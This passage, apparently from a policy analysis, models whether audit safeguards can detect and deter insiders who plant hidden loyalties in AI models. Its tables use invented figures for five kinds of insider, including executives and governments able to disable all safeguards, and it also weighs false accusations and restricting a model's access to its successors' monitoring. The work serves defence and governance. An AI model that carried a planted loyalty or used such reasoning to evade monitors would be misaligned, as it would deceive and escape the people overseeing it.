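This assumes that the checks keep using new methods. Waiting also slows research, which matters more as AI speeds up development. A 90-day wait is tolerable if a new generation of models takes a year, but hard to accept if it takes a month. The company could instead let the new model do other work while keeping it away from the data, code and monitoring of its successors.

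Slow detection weakens deterrence too. Suppose the four independent safeguards still catch 93.75% of attempts, but only 60% of those are caught in time. Even if late discovery always leads to punishment, the insider gets the gain in about 44% of attempts. The safeguards deter only people whose gain is less than about 2.1 times their loss, compared with 15 times if every detection came in time.

### How many innocent people the safeguards accuse

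A company could find loyalties faster by investigating weaker signs of tampering, but it would then suspect more innocent people. If 2,000 insiders have enough access to plant a loyalty, one of them is guilty, and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the company will accuse about 20 innocent people. Even if it always catches the guilty one, each accusation has less than a 5% chance of being correct.

Adding safeguards makes this worse if any one of them can trigger an accusation. The table assumes four independent safeguards, each of which catches half of guilty people and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones:

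| Flags needed for an accusation | Chance of catching the guilty person | Innocent people accused |
|---|---|---|
| One | 94% | About 79 |
| Two | 69% | About 1 |
| Three | 31% | Almost certainly none |

Requiring two flags spares nearly all innocent people, but a 69% chance of detection is too low to deter someone whose gain is nine times their loss. The company can reduce this trade-off by responding in stages. One flag would lead only to a discreet check of the training records, and a second flag from a different source would lead to questions or a loss of access.

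Flags on innocent people may not be independent either. A safety researcher whose job is to plant loyalties in test models could set off all four alarms through routine work. Registering such experiments in advance would prevent most of these false accusations, although an insider might try to disguise tampering as a registered experiment.

False accusations can also reduce security. Employees who have seen a colleague wrongly accused may hesitate to report a suspicion, and people who expect to be punished whether or not they obey the rules have less reason to obey them.

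### Applying the model to five kinds of insider

The calculations so far assume the same detection rate for every insider. Bunn criticized Sagan's model for a similar simplification, because guards who can defeat three attackers may be helpless against ten. Nuclear regulators deal with this by defining a design basis threat, the number and capabilities of attackers a site must be able to defeat. An AI regulator could do the same by stating what kinds of insider an audit regime has to stop.

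The next table gives an invented example for each of the five kinds of insider. All face the same four safeguards, which together catch 93.75% of attempts unless the insider can disable them all at once. The expected loss is the severity of the punishment multiplied by the chance of suffering it. The table assumes every discovery comes in time.

| Insider | Chance of disabling all four safeguards | Detection rate | Gain compared with expected loss | Detection rate needed to deter |
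|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lone engineer** | 2% | 92% | Equal | 50% |
| **Foreign state's recruit** | 5% | 89% | 9 times | 90% |
| **Colluding group** | 20% | 75% | 4 times | 80% |
| **Executive** | 60% | 38% | 19 times | 95% |
| **Government** | 90% | 9% | 99 times | 99% |

The safeguards deter the lone engineer by a wide margin. Even if each caught only 20% of attempts, together they would catch 58%, which is still above the threshold. The engineer's gain is the input most likely to change this conclusion. A bribe that raised the gain to more than about 11 times the expected loss would be enough to change it.

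The chance of punishment matters most to the recruit. Doubling the expected loss, for example by making it harder to flee, would lower the threshold for deterrence from 90% to 82%, and the safeguards would then deter the recruit. They might not deter the state, which can try again with someone else.

The colluding group depends on its members' combined access. If the company divided responsibilities so that the group's chance of disabling every safeguard fell from 20% to 10%, the detection rate would rise to 84%, which would be enough to deter the group.

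Improving each safeguard would barely raise the chance of catching the executive, who has a 60% chance of being able to disable them all. If each safeguard caught 80% of attempts instead of 50%, the overall detection rate would rise only from 38% to 40%. Halving the executive's chance of disabling them, to 30%, would raise the rate from 38% to 66%, still far below the 95% needed for deterrence. Deterring the executive would also require making punishment more likely, for example through a board or prosecutor whom the executive cannot influence.

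If the culprit is a government, improvements inside the company make almost no difference. Even if auditors in other countries halved the government's chance of disabling the safeguards, the detection rate would be about 52%, while the threshold would remain at 99% because the government also controls the police and prosecutors. The most important input is whether anyone can impose a loss on those responsible. If the culprit is only one faction of the government, and the courts and legislature remain independent, they could impose that loss, and the figures would be more like the executive's.
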